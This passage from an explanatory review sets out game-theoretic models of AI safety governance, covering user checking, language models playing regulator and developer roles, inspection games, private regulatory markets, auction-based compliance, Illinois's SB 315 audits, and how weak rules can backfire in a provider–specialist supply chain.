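The model probably overstates how easy it is to sustain good journalism, because it fixes the chance that a guess is wrong. If 95% of developers are safe, a commentator who recommends every system without checking is wrong only 5% of the time. With the same reputational stakes, investigating would then be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.1. Successful reporting would remove the reason to investigate, just as successful enforcement did for regulators rewarded for catching unsafe developers. Very large penalties for mistakes could help. Raising the penalty for recommending an unsafe system from 1 to 19 would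 return the limit on the cost of investigating to 1.

Reporting influences developers only through users' decisions to adopt a system, so it gives a developer no reason to prevent accidents inside its own laboratory before the system goes on sale. Users may also ignore a warning if the system benefits them and harms somebody else.

### Users who stop checking

In the models so far, users decide once whether to adopt a system. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a user who deals with the same developer repeatedly and can check its behaviour at a cost. It defines trust as checking less often. Some users check in every round and stop using a system if it is unsafe. Trusting users do the same until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, and then check only occasionally. Others adopt the system and never check, and some never adopt it.

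The next table shows average payoffs per round over ten rounds. A check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.5, safety work lowers the developer's by 0.5, and the fine for unsafe development is only 0.1. After three safe rounds, trusting users check in only a quarter of rounds.

| User | User's payoff with a safe developer | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
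| Checks less after three safe rounds | 3.76 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Adopts and never checks | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.90 |

When developers are safe, users who never check do best. They benefit from other users' vigilance without the effort of checking, so more users copy them. An unsafe developer earns little from users who check, because they leave after the first round, but it earns more than a safe developer once fewer than about 11% of adopting users check.

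The developer then gains 0.4 per round by skipping safety work, while a user who never checks goes from gaining 4 to losing 0.8. The developer has shifted the risk onto its users and saves much less than they lose. Users who notice that others are doing better eventually stop adopting the system, which leaves everyone worse off.

In the simulations with this small fine, developers became safe when checks cost very little. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at 1 both safety and adoption collapsed. Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned by trial and error from their own payoffs instead of copying others. With this kind of learning, safety persisted at a cost of 1 but disappeared at 2. When the agents experimented in 10% of rounds instead of 1%, 56% of developers were safe at a cost of 2. Frequent experimentation keeps several user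 strategies in use, including some that involve checking.

This supports measures that make checking easier, such as standard documentation, accessible audits and independent evaluations. Not everyone has to check, and no one has to check all the time.

The model leaves out the obvious danger that a developer will behave safely until users relax and then cut corners. Occasional checks should deter most of this. With a check in a quarter of rounds, a developer that skips safety work once saves 0.4 but has a one-in-four chance of losing at least the next round's profit of 3.5. The temptation is greatest in the last round, when there is no later profit to lose.

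*Trust or Check?* assumes that a fine falls automatically on every unsafe developer whose system a user adopts. Under that assumption, a fine larger than the cost of safety work would keep developers working safely even if no user checked on them. But automatic fines require a reliable regulator, and self-interest alone did not produce one in the three-party model.

### Language models in the same roles

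In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave these roles to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They used written instructions to describe the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues' game. In each game, the same language model played the user, the developer and the regulator, and the three players could not communicate. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral's Mistral Large in single-round and ten-round games, varying the cost of enforcement, the reward for catching unsafe developers and the harm from an unsafe system.

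The two models reacted in opposite ways to conditional trust in single games. The theory predicts that everyone will cooperate with enforcement at 0.5 and that cooperation will break down with enforcement at 5. GPT-4o players tended to cooperate in both cases. Mistral Large players mostly refused AI, skipped safety work and did not enforce at 0.5, and their cooperation broke down at 5 as predicted.

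Without conditional trust, GPT-4o users mostly refused to adopt, and GPT-4o regulators enforced more often than the theory predicts, especially when the reward was high. Mistral Large players preferred full cooperation even when enforcement cost 5. A regulator in that position earns −1 by enforcing and 4 by not enforcing, so payoffs do not easily explain this choice.

GPT-4o and Mistral Large still behaved differently when the game was repeated. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators cooperated at first but less as the game went on, while users' trust stayed low. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered. When the researchers gave one player a personality, such as a strict regulator or a cautious user, players mostly stopped cooperating under both models, although enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly and trust was conditional.

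Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the language models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes from their training data. They compare choosing a language model to choosing a sample of people for a human experiment, and warn against automating AI governance.

Balabanova and colleagues ran single games with the same two models, adding a commentator as the fourth player. Commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough. Regulators did not enforce when commentators investigated developers, as the theory predicts. But they also mostly failed to enforce when commentators investigated regulators, which contradicts the theory.

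The wording of the instructions may have affected these results. The paper's sample prompt labels the choices only "Option A" and "Option B", without explaining which is which. It describes the lax choice first for both the regulator and the developer, but the payoffs show that Option A is the careful choice for both. A model that relied on the order of the description instead of working through the payoffs could have confused the two options.

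Newer models have superseded both GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Because these two chose differently in the same game, their choices are a poor guide to how current models would act as regulators or users, and a worse guide to how people would act.

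## Auditors and the chance of being caught

A developer's chance of being caught depends on how often and how thoroughly auditors inspect its safety work. Like the regulators in the previous section, auditors adjust their effort according to what they gain from it.

### The inspection game

The simplest model has one developer and one auditor. The developer gains g by skipping safety work and pays a fine F if the auditor inspects it. Each audit costs the auditor k, and the auditor earns R for each violation it finds. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. With g = 2, F = 10, k = 1 and R = 5, the payoffs are:

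| Developer | Auditor | Developer gets | Auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips safety | Audits | −8 | 4 |
| Skips safety | Does not | 2 | 0 |
| Safe | Audits | 0 | −1 |
| Safe | Does not | 0 | 0 |

These payoffs create the same cycle as rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the only equilibrium of such a game is mixed, meaning that both sides choose at random with fixed probabilities.

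Each probability must leave the other side indifferent, since otherwise that side would settle on one choice. Let a be the probability of an audit and v the probability of a violation:

- The developer is indifferent when g − aF = 0, so a = g/F.
- The auditor is indifferent when vR − k = 0, so v = k/R.

With these numbers, the probabilities of an audit and of a violation are both 0.2. Doubling the fine to 20 halves the audit rate to 0.1 but leaves violations at 0.2, as happened with the rewarded regulators. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this result by its established name, the "paradox of penalties". Doubling the auditor's reward or halving the cost of an audit would instead cut violations to 0.1.

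If an audit finds a violation only half the time, the auditor's expected reward halves and the violation rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The audit rate also rises to 0.4, because each audit deters less.

Audits vary in depth, and a developer that is caught may face more than a fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who chooses how intensively to check whether an AI operator has removed certain data from a trained model. An operator that fails the audit pays a fine and must also remove the data properly, which makes its model perform worse. If the developer in the example likewise had to do the safety work it had skipped, it would lose its gain of 2 and pay the fine of 10 if caught. An audit rate of 17% would then be enough to make it indifferent between doing the work and skipping it.

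### When a larger fine does reduce violations

The paradox disappears if the auditor keeps the fine, as the inspector does in *Inspection and crime prevention*. The auditor's reward then rises with the fine, so violations would occur 10% of the time with a fine of 10 and 5% of the time with a fine of 20.

People also behave somewhat differently from what the equilibrium predicts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* reviews experiments in which inspectors inspected less when punishments were higher, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to penalties more than it predicts. A larger fine might therefore reduce violations even when the auditor's reward stays the same.

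The most useful exception for policy arises when the auditor commits to an audit rate in advance, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call leadership in *Inspection games*. Suppose a law requires the auditor to inspect a randomly chosen 21% of developers. A developer that skips safety then expects a payoff of 2 − 0.21 × 10 = −0.1, so no developer skips safety. With a fine of 20, inspecting 11% is enough. The larger fine now saves money on audits without allowing more violations.

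*Audit Games* (2013) analyses an auditor who can inspect only one of several targets. The auditor announces the probability of inspecting each target, and the offender then chooses which one to attack. By the arithmetic above, a single audit with an equal chance of falling on each developer could deter four developers with a fine of 10, or nine with a fine of 20.

An auditor that earns money only from catching violations would not choose the compulsory rate, because it would pay for audits and catch nobody. In the mixed equilibrium it at least breaks even. The public gets the benefit of the compulsory rate. If each violation does 10 units of harm, the mixed equilibrium results in 2 units of harm and 0.2 in audit costs per developer, while the compulsory rate raises audit costs to 0.21 and prevents the harm. Whoever represents the public therefore has to commit to the rate, and the commitment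 has to be binding, because an auditor facing only safe developers has an incentive to stop auditing.

Commitment can also be wasteful. *Commitment versus Flexibility*, a paper on law enforcement, gives the example of an environmental agency that announces it will investigate every pollution incident in a certain class, however trivial. This deters polluters but involves too much enforcement.

A limited budget creates another difficulty. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with fewer inspections than periods. Suppose an auditor has one audit for two years, and a developer loses as much from getting caught as it gains from a successful violation. The auditor's best plan is to use the audit in the first year with a probability of one third. If the auditor commits to this plan, the developer is safe while the audit is still available and skips safety in the second year if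 the audit has been used. Even under the best plan, then, a violation succeeds a third of the time. Keeping developers uncertain about whether another audit is coming would help.

### A market for private regulators

Governments may lack the staff and tools to audit advanced AI themselves. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets, in which the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every developer has to hire one. Competition might then lead the private regulators to invent better tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model how the government should pay them. (The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), calls them auditors.)

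A private regulator chooses high or low quality, and developers see this choice before they decide how to behave in the short race described earlier. High quality costs the regulator 1 more and lets it catch an unsafe developer 60% of the time, while a low-quality regulator catches nobody. The regulator slows any unsafe developer it catches to half the speed of a safe one, which leaves that developer a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival.

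These are a developer's payoffs per round at a private risk of 0.6, with s = 1.5 and B/W = 100:

| Own choice and rival's choice | Low-quality regulator | High-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 49 | 49 |
| Safe against unsafe | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe against safe | 60 | 44 |
| Both unsafe | 30 | 25 |

(The formula printed for an unsafe developer against a safe one leaves out the speed advantage. The table puts it back.)

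The race is a prisoner's dilemma under a low-quality regulator, but under a high-quality one, developing safely is the better choice whatever the rival does. A developer that adapts to its regulator will therefore be safe only under high-quality regulation. For regulation to have this effect, the chance of detecting unsafe development has to exceed roughly 42%.

If the government paid every regulator the same amount and couldn't tell good ones from bad, low quality would still be more profitable. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A bounty rewards the regulator for each unsafe developer it catches. A vigilant payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator has missed unsafe development. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn:

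| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under high quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row explains most of the results. Under the bounty scheme, a regulator that spends 1 on better detection makes its developers safe, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. Under the vigilant scheme, the same regulator keeps its payment of 1.2, while a low-quality regulator misses the unsafe developers and loses the payment. In the simulations, bounties had almost no effect on regulators or developers, while vigilant payments led many regulators in the dilemma zone to choose high quality.

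The payment of 1.2 makes bounties look a little worse than they are, because it would not cover the cost of good detection even if every developer were unsafe; that would take a bounty above 1/0.6, or 1.67. But a larger bounty would attract regulators only until developers adapted, after which a high-quality regulator would lose 1 regardless of the bounty's size.

This is worse than in the inspection game, where rewards for catching violations kept the violation rate down to 20%, because developers here can see how good their regulator is. If they couldn't, a bounty of 5 would make good detection profitable whenever more than a third of developers were unsafe. Keeping some of an auditor's methods secret could therefore make bounties work better, though never well enough to remove every violation.

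Bova and colleagues also object that bounties might lead regulators to invent or exaggerate violations when there are few real ones to find, and might lead safety advocates inside AI companies to see regulators as enemies. A reputation system that rates regulators by how many offenders they expose could unintentionally have the same effect as a bounty.

### How much a vigilant payment has to be

When developers adapt to their regulator, high quality pays if

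payment > extra cost of high quality / (1 − d²),

where d is the detection rate of a low-quality regulator. The rate is squared because a regulator of two unsafe developers must catch both to keep its payment. At d = 0, the payment only has to exceed 1. At d = 0.5, it has to exceed 1.33, because a low-quality regulator would sometimes keep the payment by luck.

Even a sufficient payment doesn't keep every regulator at high quality. If developers get used to being safe whoever regulates them, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one 0.2, so regulators become lax and unsafe development returns. The payment is also too small to keep regulators at high quality in a market where developers are unsafe regardless, which would take more than 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Bova and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because regulators then give up where they cannot deter unsafe development,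 which in their model is often where it does little harm.

The detection rate can also be too high. In the example, a rate of 60% lowers the risk threshold above which safety spreads, from nearly 0.8 to about 0.43. A rate of 70% lowers it to about 0.24, which is below the collective threshold of 0.33 and so counts as over-regulation. In the simulations, a rate of about 60% worked best on average across many levels of risk and speed. A government could not set this rate precisely, and it would first have to learn what rate its auditors achieve.

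The conclusion that private regulators handle uncertainty better than a government regulator depends on the same view of over-regulation. A government regulator with 60% detection eliminated unsafe development in the dilemma zone, which the market did not. It ranked below the market because it kept enforcing where risk was low. But risk counts as low whenever it is below the collective threshold, which can be high. Bova and colleagues give the example of language models with a disaster risk of around 50% and a speed advantage of around 4, and conclude that a regulatory market would mainly over-regulate them. The threshold at that speed is 0.75, so developing a technology with a disaster risk of around 50% counts as acceptable innovation in the model.

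When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders worth a fifth of society's benefit from getting AI sooner, regulatory markets improve welfare much more. If the harm is large enough, over-regulation becomes a minor concern. Such harm also weakens the case for letting regulators withdraw, since developers may be hardest to deter when others bear most of the damage.

Another assumption is that the government always discovers what a regulator missed. If it discovers only one miss in four, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment after the other three, and the payment has to exceed 4 instead of 1 to make high quality worthwhile. Vigilant payments thus shift part of the detection problem to the government, which must be able to monitor AI companies independently.

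*Audit the Auditors* (2026) suggests that committing to checks in advance also helps when the auditors themselves are being checked. It models a stakeholder who relies on an audit and can verify the auditor's work. If the stakeholder commits to a level of verification first, giving the auditor a larger incentive to avoid failure increases both verification and the auditor's effort. Checking becomes more valuable because the auditor responds more strongly to the threat of being checked, whereas in the simple inspection game a larger penalty reduced checking.

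The number of developers may also matter. The simulations used 50 developers and 50 private regulators. Reducing the regulators to 10 made no difference, according to the journal version, but reducing the developers to 10 weakened the benefits. The frontier of AI has fewer than 10 large developers.

### Paying the safest developers with an auction

Auditing against a minimum standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a contest in which they would. It works like this:

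1. The regulator sets a minimum level of compliance.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model compliant and submits the model.
3. The regulator bars models below the minimum and pairs the others at random.
4. Both developers in a pair may deploy their models, and the one with the more compliant model also receives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

Economists call this an all-pay auction because every developer pays its bid, the money it spends on compliance, whether or not it wins.

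Suppose that reaching the minimum costs 0.5. Without a premium, a developer that values deployment at 0.6 spends exactly 0.5, and one that values it at 0.45 stays out. Now add a premium that developers value at between 0 and 0.5, with all values equally likely. In equilibrium, a developer that values the premium at v spends v² more than the minimum. At v = 0.3, it spends an extra 0.09 and has a 60% chance of winning, so its expected profit from the contest is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.09. If it spent less, its expected winnings would fall by more than it saved.

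The expected profit also attracts developers that would otherwise stay out. The developer that values deployment at 0.45 now expects a total return of 0.54, more than the basic cost of 0.5, so it takes part.

Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction increased spending on compliance by up to about 20% and participation by up to about 15%, compared with a minimum standard alone. They calculated these figures from invented distributions of value, not data from real companies. Developers' total valuations were either spread evenly between 0 and 1 or concentrated around the middle of that range. The premium's share of that total was spread evenly between zero and half. Participation hardly changed when the minimum standard was very cheap or very expensive to meet.

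The auction in this comparison also includes extra money, and any subsidy for compliant models might have produced part of the increase in participation. A fairer test would compare the auction with a flat subsidy for every developer that met the standard. A flat subsidy wouldn't give developers a reason to exceed the minimum, though, as the contest does.

No developer would spend more on winning the premium than it is worth, so the size of the premium limits how much safety it adds. The paper's illustrations are a tax credit of $10,000 and a model whose deployment is worth $3 billion to Google. A $10,000 premium could lead each developer to spend at most $10,000 more on safety. Faster approval might be worth far more in a race, because it would give the safer developer back the speed it otherwise gives up.

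The regulator must also be able to measure compliance accurately on a single scale, and more spending must always improve the score. Bornstein and colleagues tested the second assumption on a program that classified faces by gender. As the share of minority faces in its training data rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. That supports the assumption for one kind of fairness. For rare disasters, the score would be less reliable, and developers might spend money on passing the test instead of making the system safe.

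### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires independent third-party audits of frontier AI. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an auditor every year.

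This guarantees that an audit will happen, which the inspection game left to chance, but not how hard the auditor will look. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying for security reasons. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. Since developers write their own frameworks, a developer could pass an audit more easily by making modest promises than ambitious ones.

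The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than a day's sales. A fine that small could not offset a large gain from winning a race, even if the auditor caught every violation.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The payment cannot depend on what the auditor finds, which rules out both bounties and extra pay for a favourable report. But this also makes the fee similar to the flat payment in the regulatory-market model, which gave regulators no reason to choose high quality. An auditor may also hope to be hired again next year, and the Act does not require developers to change auditors or justify replacing one.

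*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may start "rubber stamping", as happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. *Both Eyes Open* leaves out part of this danger because its model matches developers with regulators instead of letting developers choose. A developer that would act safely only under a thorough auditor has good reason to hire a lax one if it can choose.

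The Act's civil penalties apply to developers, so an auditor that misses a violation faces no penalty under it. The auditor could still lose its reputation, or face consequences under other laws or its contract. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must explain the audit's methods, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. Reports of serious incidents and protected disclosures by employees could later reveal what the auditor missed.

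A rough calculation shows how much an auditor would have to lose from being caught missing a violation to justify a thorough audit. Suppose a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a superficial one and finds 60% of violations, while the superficial audit finds none. If developers violate the rules 20% of the time and a quarter of missed violations come to light, the thorough audit reduces the auditor's chance of being caught by 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 3 percentage points. The loss would then have to exceed $33 million. If developers instead always broke the rules when the audit was superficial and never when it was thorough, a loss of just over $4 million would be enough.

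Insurers or regulators, rather than developers, could pay auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls these options promising but recommends no particular one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act. It could collect audit fees in the same way, assign the auditors itself, and reclaim the fee from any auditor later found to have missed a violation. This would come close to a vigilant payment, but if only a quarter of misses were discovered, the fee would have to be at least four times the extra cost of a thorough audit.

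## Safety rules in a supply chain of developers

The developers in the earlier models only compete with one another, but many real developers also supply or buy from one another. A company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes, for example, would probably build it on a general-purpose model from a large laboratory. The laboratory trains and tests the model, and the software company checks the summaries for errors. Because both do part of the safety work, a rule for one can change how much the other does.

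Benjamin Laufer, in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, compares this to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on large suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own quality controls because restaurants have to inspect the food anyway.

### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, turn this idea into a game between a general-purpose provider and a specialist that adapts the provider's system for one market. The game has four steps:

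1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the provider, the specialist or both.
2. The provider builds a system with some level of safety and performance.
3. The specialist adapts the system and can raise both levels but not lower them.
4. The product earns revenue, which rises with its safety and performance. The provider gets a fixed share and the specialist gets the rest.

If either firm pulls out, both earn nothing.

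The simplest version leaves out performance. Let x be the safety that the provider builds in and y the safety that the specialist adds, so that the final product has safety x + y. In the worked case, each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, the firms split revenue equally, and the cost of safety work rises with its square:

provider's profit = (x + y)/2 − x²

specialist's profit = (x + y)/2 − y²

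Solving such a game starts with the last move, which is the specialist's. The specialist adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at y = 0.25 whatever the provider has done. The provider can predict this, and its own best choice is also 0.25. Without a rule, the final product therefore has a safety of 0.50 and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose that the specialist's product must have a safety of at least 0.49. The firms already exceed this, but the rule lets the provider stop doing safety work and force the specialist to supply the whole 0.49. This costs the specialist 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The provider earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875. The provider's safety work has fallen by 0.25 while the specialist's has risen by only 0.24, so the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

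The rule matters because the specialist previously added 0.25 to safety no matter how much the provider contributed. Any safety the provider left out would have been missing from the final product, and both firms would have lost revenue. Under the rule, the specialist has to make up the shortfall.

The drop in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a lower minimum can cause a larger one. The provider gains by doing nothing whenever half the minimum is more than 0.1875, so any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A minimum of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.50 raises safety until it becomes so strict that the firms pull out.

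The same formulas give the results of other rules:

| Minimum level of safety | Provider's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
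| 1 for the specialist's product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the provider's system | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the provider's system and 1 for the specialist's product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

*Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026) reported on the paper the day after the journal PNAS published it on 20 July 2026. The headline is broader than the paper's result, because in the model a weak minimum safety standard for the provider alone never lowers safety, and a very weak one for the specialist changes nothing.

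### When backfiring occurs

The range of harmful rules depends on how the firms split the revenue. If the provider gets 20%, a rule backfires only if it is set between 0.45 and 0.50. If the provider gets 80%, the range widens to about 0.30 to 0.50. A provider with a larger share does more safety work voluntarily, so it can save more by passing that work on.

For this kind of cost, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum for the specialist backfires whenever both firms get part of the revenue. Once performance is back in the model, their proof requires both firms to invest in safety as well as performance when there is no rule. This is the case if the two kinds of work make each other cheaper, don't affect each other's cost, or make each other only moderately more expensive. (The June 2025 version of the theorem puts the harmful minimum just below the provider's own level of safety,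 which is 0.25 in the example. A minimum there would have no effect. It has to be just below the safety of the final product.)

Firms that knew about the rule might agree on a different revenue split. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 games with different minimums and revenue shares, and let the firms choose the share that maximised the sum of their profits, the product, or the smaller of the two. Some rules backfired under all three methods. A new split changes how much each firm wants to invest, but it doesn't oblige either to invest more.

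### A rule that benefits both firms

Both firms would be better off if each did 0.50 of safety work. The product would be twice as safe, and each firm would earn 0.25 instead of 0.1875. But they can't rely on a promise to do this. Once the provider has done its 0.50, the specialist earns 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25 of safety work, compared with 0.25 if it keeps its promise. That would leave the provider with 0.125, so it has no reason to keep its promise either. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn.

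A minimum of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the final product removes both temptations. Laufer and colleagues call such a rule a commitment device. The firms together gain 0.125 from it, so they would pay up to that amount for it. The first version of the paper suggests this might help explain why some companies call for regulation.

A minimum of 1 for the specialist alone would make the product just as safe, but it would transfer the specialist's whole profit to the provider. The specialist would then withdraw if its costs were any higher than the provider had expected.

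A rule can backfire even if it covers both firms. With minimums of 0.1 for the provider and 0.45 for the final product, the provider cuts its safety work to 0.1, earns 0.215, and leaves the product with a safety of 0.45. To rule out backfiring entirely in this example, the provider's minimum has to be at least 0.25, the level it would have chosen without any rule. A regulator could therefore prevent backfiring without working out the ideal level of safety, if it could stop the provider from doing less safety work than before.

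The case for regulation as a commitment device is incomplete, because the firms could write the same minimums into their contract. Laufer and colleagues model only contracts that split revenue in fixed proportions, and acknowledge that other contracts might work better. If a regulator can measure the provider's safety work well enough to enforce a minimum, a large customer might be able to as well. A small software company may lack both the access to measure that work and the bargaining power to demand a minimum.

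### When the provider's customers compete

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider with several competing customers. One of the paper's examples is a group of travel agencies that use the same language model for their chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation. The provider doesn't bear this cost, but it can charge more for a safer model. The order of moves is:

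1. The provider decides how much data to collect for safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies decide how much to produce, and prices adjust to demand.

If an agency has N examples of safety data, its cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β. Here b measures the cost of accidents and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. The provider's data counts for less than the agency's own because it fits the agency's work less well. An agency adds data until the total reaches

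N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the cost of an example and A measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. If the provider supplies more, the agency adds less and still reaches the same total.

Competition raises this total above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. The agency counts those sales as a gain, but the industry as a whole does not. With m agencies, A is

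(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

times as large as it would be if the agencies maximised their joint profit, where γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the ratio is 2.33. If β is 1, each agency then aims for 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's total by about 17%, because each sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent. The total that would maximise industry profit falls by 38%, so the gap between the two grows.

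The extra safety isn't necessarily wasteful either. Tsoy calculates market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from what they buy to the industry's profit. Five agencies exceed the safety level that maximizes market welfare only if γ is above 0.59, and two agencies never do. Market welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, so even an industry that exceeds this level may be investing too little in safety.

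### Why the provider does too little

Suppose each of the five agencies wants a total of 100 examples of safety data. An agency pays 20 for an example and the provider pays 1, but n of the provider's examples are worth only √n of an agency's own. Each agency pays the provider a flat subscription, and the two have equal bargaining power.

In this case, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects 625 examples, which are worth 25 to each agency, and that each agency adds 75 of its own. If the provider collected 2,500 examples instead, they would be worth 50 to each agency. The extra examples would cost the provider 1,875 and save the agencies 2,500 in total, but fees would rise by only half of that saving, or 1,250, so the provider would lose money on them.

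The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more, but they bargain separately, and only after the provider has invested. If the agencies paid per use, the provider would collect only about 459 examples, because a per-use fee raises the cost of each sale and leaves less profit to share.

In this example, the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce it, because each agency still reaches 100. With enough customers, the provider may invest so much that the agencies add nothing. The provider's investment alone then determines how safe the products are, so underinvestment reduces safety.

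### Comparing the interventions

For the same five agencies, with β = 1, the formulas predict the following effects:

| Intervention | Each agency's total safety data | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | |
| Agencies must have at least 90 | 100 | None |
| Agencies must have at least 120 | 120 | Agencies earn less |
| Provider must collect at least 2,500 examples | 100 | Combined cost of data falls by 625, but the provider earns less |
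| Accidents cost agencies four times as much, for example because of fines | 200 | Profits fall |
| Subsidy halves the agencies' cost of data | 141 | The government pays, and the provider does less |
| Subsidy halves the provider's cost of data | 100 | The government pays, and the agencies do less |

The two measures aimed at the provider make safety cheaper to achieve but don't increase it here, because the agencies respond by doing less. They would increase it if the provider already did so much that the agencies added nothing. Overly strict rules can backfire by making agencies give up the language model or by driving the provider out of the market.

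Fines require no public funding beyond enforcement, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies do require public funding, although Tsoy suggests that taxes on the firms could pay for part of a subsidy to the provider. Making the provider liable for accidents has similar results in the model.

### Which firm to regulate

A weak minimum for the specialist can reduce safety in Laufer and colleagues' model but does nothing in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in the earlier model and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. One can trace it to two assumptions:

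- Tsoy's agencies top up the provider's data to a fixed total even without a rule, so a weak minimum gives the provider nothing new to exploit. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount and fills gaps only when the law requires it.
- Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, so leaving more work to the agencies lowers the fee. In the other model, the provider's share of revenue stays the same however much work it leaves to the specialist.

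Safety rules are more likely to backfire where contracts fix the provider's share in advance and customers don't make up for what the provider leaves out. A regulator could investigate whether both conditions hold.

Despite this difference, the models share two results. In both, a minimum safety level for the provider alone doesn't make the final product less safe unless it is so strict that the provider leaves. A minimum for the final product also raises safety in both, if it is higher than what the market already delivers and the firms stay in business. For a regulator who doesn't know which model is closer to the truth, the riskiest choice is a modest rule for the specialist alone. That regulator could therefore require the provider to do at least as much for safety as it does now, and set a minimum for the final product above its current level.

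The EU's AI Act already places different duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and on companies that build applications. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer says that the model doesn't measure the effects of any existing law or show whether to use liability, audits, taxes or another instrument. Whether the Act backfires depends on how demanding its duties are for each kind of company, relative to what that company would do anyway.

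### Cheating, inherited flaws and hidden harm

Both models assume perfect enforcement, but auditors miss violations in practice. With a minimum of 0.49, the specialist earns only 0.005 by complying, but 0.0625 by adding just 0.25 if nobody checks. If the provider has already stopped its own safety work because it trusted the rule, the product ends up with a safety of 0.25, half the level without regulation. A provider that expected the specialist to cheat would resume contributing 0.25 itself, so poor enforcement is most dangerous when the provider overestimates how well the rule is enforced.

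Treating safety as a single number also means the specialist can make up for any work the provider leaves out. Laufer's own article casts doubt on this, because a software company cannot easily find weaknesses its product inherited from the general-purpose model. So a product could meet the specialist's minimum and still contain flaws that only the provider could have fixed. Tsoy gives the provider's data less weight but still measures both firms' work on the same scale.

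Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist who adapts a model to improve its performance can also weaken its safeguards, especially if the provider has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In their game-theoretic model, however, the specialist can never lower safety. If it could, a minimum safety standard for the provider would guarantee less about the safety of the final product.

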